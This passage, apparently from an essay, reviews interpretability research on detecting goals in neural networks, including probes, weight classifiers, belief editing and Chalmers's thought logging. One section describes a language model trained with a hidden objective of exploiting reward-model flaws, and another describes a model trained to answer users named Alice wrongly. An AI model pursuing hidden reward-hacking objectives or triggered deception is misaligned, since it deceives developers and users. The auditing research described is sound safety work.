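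This shows that the training method leaves traces in a network's activity, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that learns from one token in each text is still learning to predict the next token, and nothing in the procedure rewards it for looking further ahead. The classifier could be detecting how much feedback the model received.

A test in a taxi-driving game gives another reason for doubt. Xu and Rivera trained similar classifiers on policies for the game, then altered 70 to 80 actions in some other policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed. They accept this as evidence against the classifiers, and suggest that the classifiers were detecting something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays in the same state. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed set of goal-directed and non-goal-directed networks on which to test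 such a classifier.

### Reading a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about this approach. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

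But the weights determine how a network behaves, so if the two tasks require different answers, the weights must contain information about which task the network learned. Someone could find out by testing the network on both tasks and seeing which it did well. The experiment shows only that these classifiers could not extract that information from a list of weights.

This is difficult partly because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Units in the same position can therefore have different roles in two networks that behave identically, and a classifier has to learn to ignore the order of the units.

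Probes of internal activity mostly avoid the problem because researchers train and test them on a single network. A channel that represents "push right" in one Sokoban puzzle represents the same thing in the next. Xu and Rivera compared copies of one pretrained model, whose units probably kept roughly the same roles. The failure on raw weights is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can find a goal in one network's activity. It gives more reason to doubt that one detector could recognise a goal in networks that learned separately.

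Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study in which El-Gaby and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice. The mice represented their progress through a task and did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it.

### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have an objective they had chosen, so that there was a known answer to check findings against. They first trained it on documents about supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the particular exploits it had been trained to perform.

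Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not have its weights or training data.

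This was a fairer test than looking for a goal that the researchers had already guessed. But the successful teams combined several kinds of evidence, so their success does not show that internal activity alone would have been enough to identify the objective. The objective may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because the training documents described the flaws in words. A goal that emerged through trial and error, like running right in CoinRun, might not match any such description.

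Knowing what someone trained into a model does not always show what the model is trying to do. Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. It probably has a learned response to the name and is not trying to make Alice believe anything. The model with the planted objective is a better test case because it exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Changing its beliefs about what reward models prefer, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders, would be a stronger test of whether it was pursuing the reward models' approval.

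### What a complete reading would contain

On Chalmers's account, methods like these would ultimately have to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, which he calls propositional interpretability. In "the mouse wants the cheese to be on the left", the proposition is that the cheese is on the left and the attitude is desire. A mouse that believes the cheese is on the left will go left, while one that only wants it to be there may have reason to go right.

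Finding the concepts in a network is therefore not enough to identify its goals or beliefs. If the concepts "war" and "start" are both active, the system might aim to start a war or to prevent one, or it might only believe that a war has started. Chalmers proposes a long-term target he calls thought logging, which would list a system's important attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win with probability 0.8, the new goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

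One limitation of current methods is that researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they can only find what they thought to look for. Feng and colleagues partly overcame this in 2024 with probes that detect names and countries, and another that detects which name belongs with which country. Together, these probes can produce many statements about who lives where, but no other kind of statement.

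Changing what a network appears to believe has also proved unreliable. Meng and colleagues found the part of a language model that mattered most for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The edited model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began by saying that Rome has a tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had changed a link between phrases more than a belief about the world.

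Researchers have studied goals much less than beliefs, and Chalmers notes that this editing method does not yet apply to goals. A log would also need to include inactive attitudes. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a network holds such standing beliefs in its weights. It may hold standing goals there too, so a researcher who records only the activity during one task could miss them. The log would also need information about the system's surroundings, which help determine what its states refer to.

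Researchers could already fill in part of a log for the Sokoban network, because some of its channels show where the targets are and others show which way it will push each box. They could enter "get every box onto a target" as its goal, but they would be inferring this from the network's training and behaviour. To base the entry on internal structure, they would have to find what makes the network start routes at targets, and alter it so that the network planned routes to some other kind of square.
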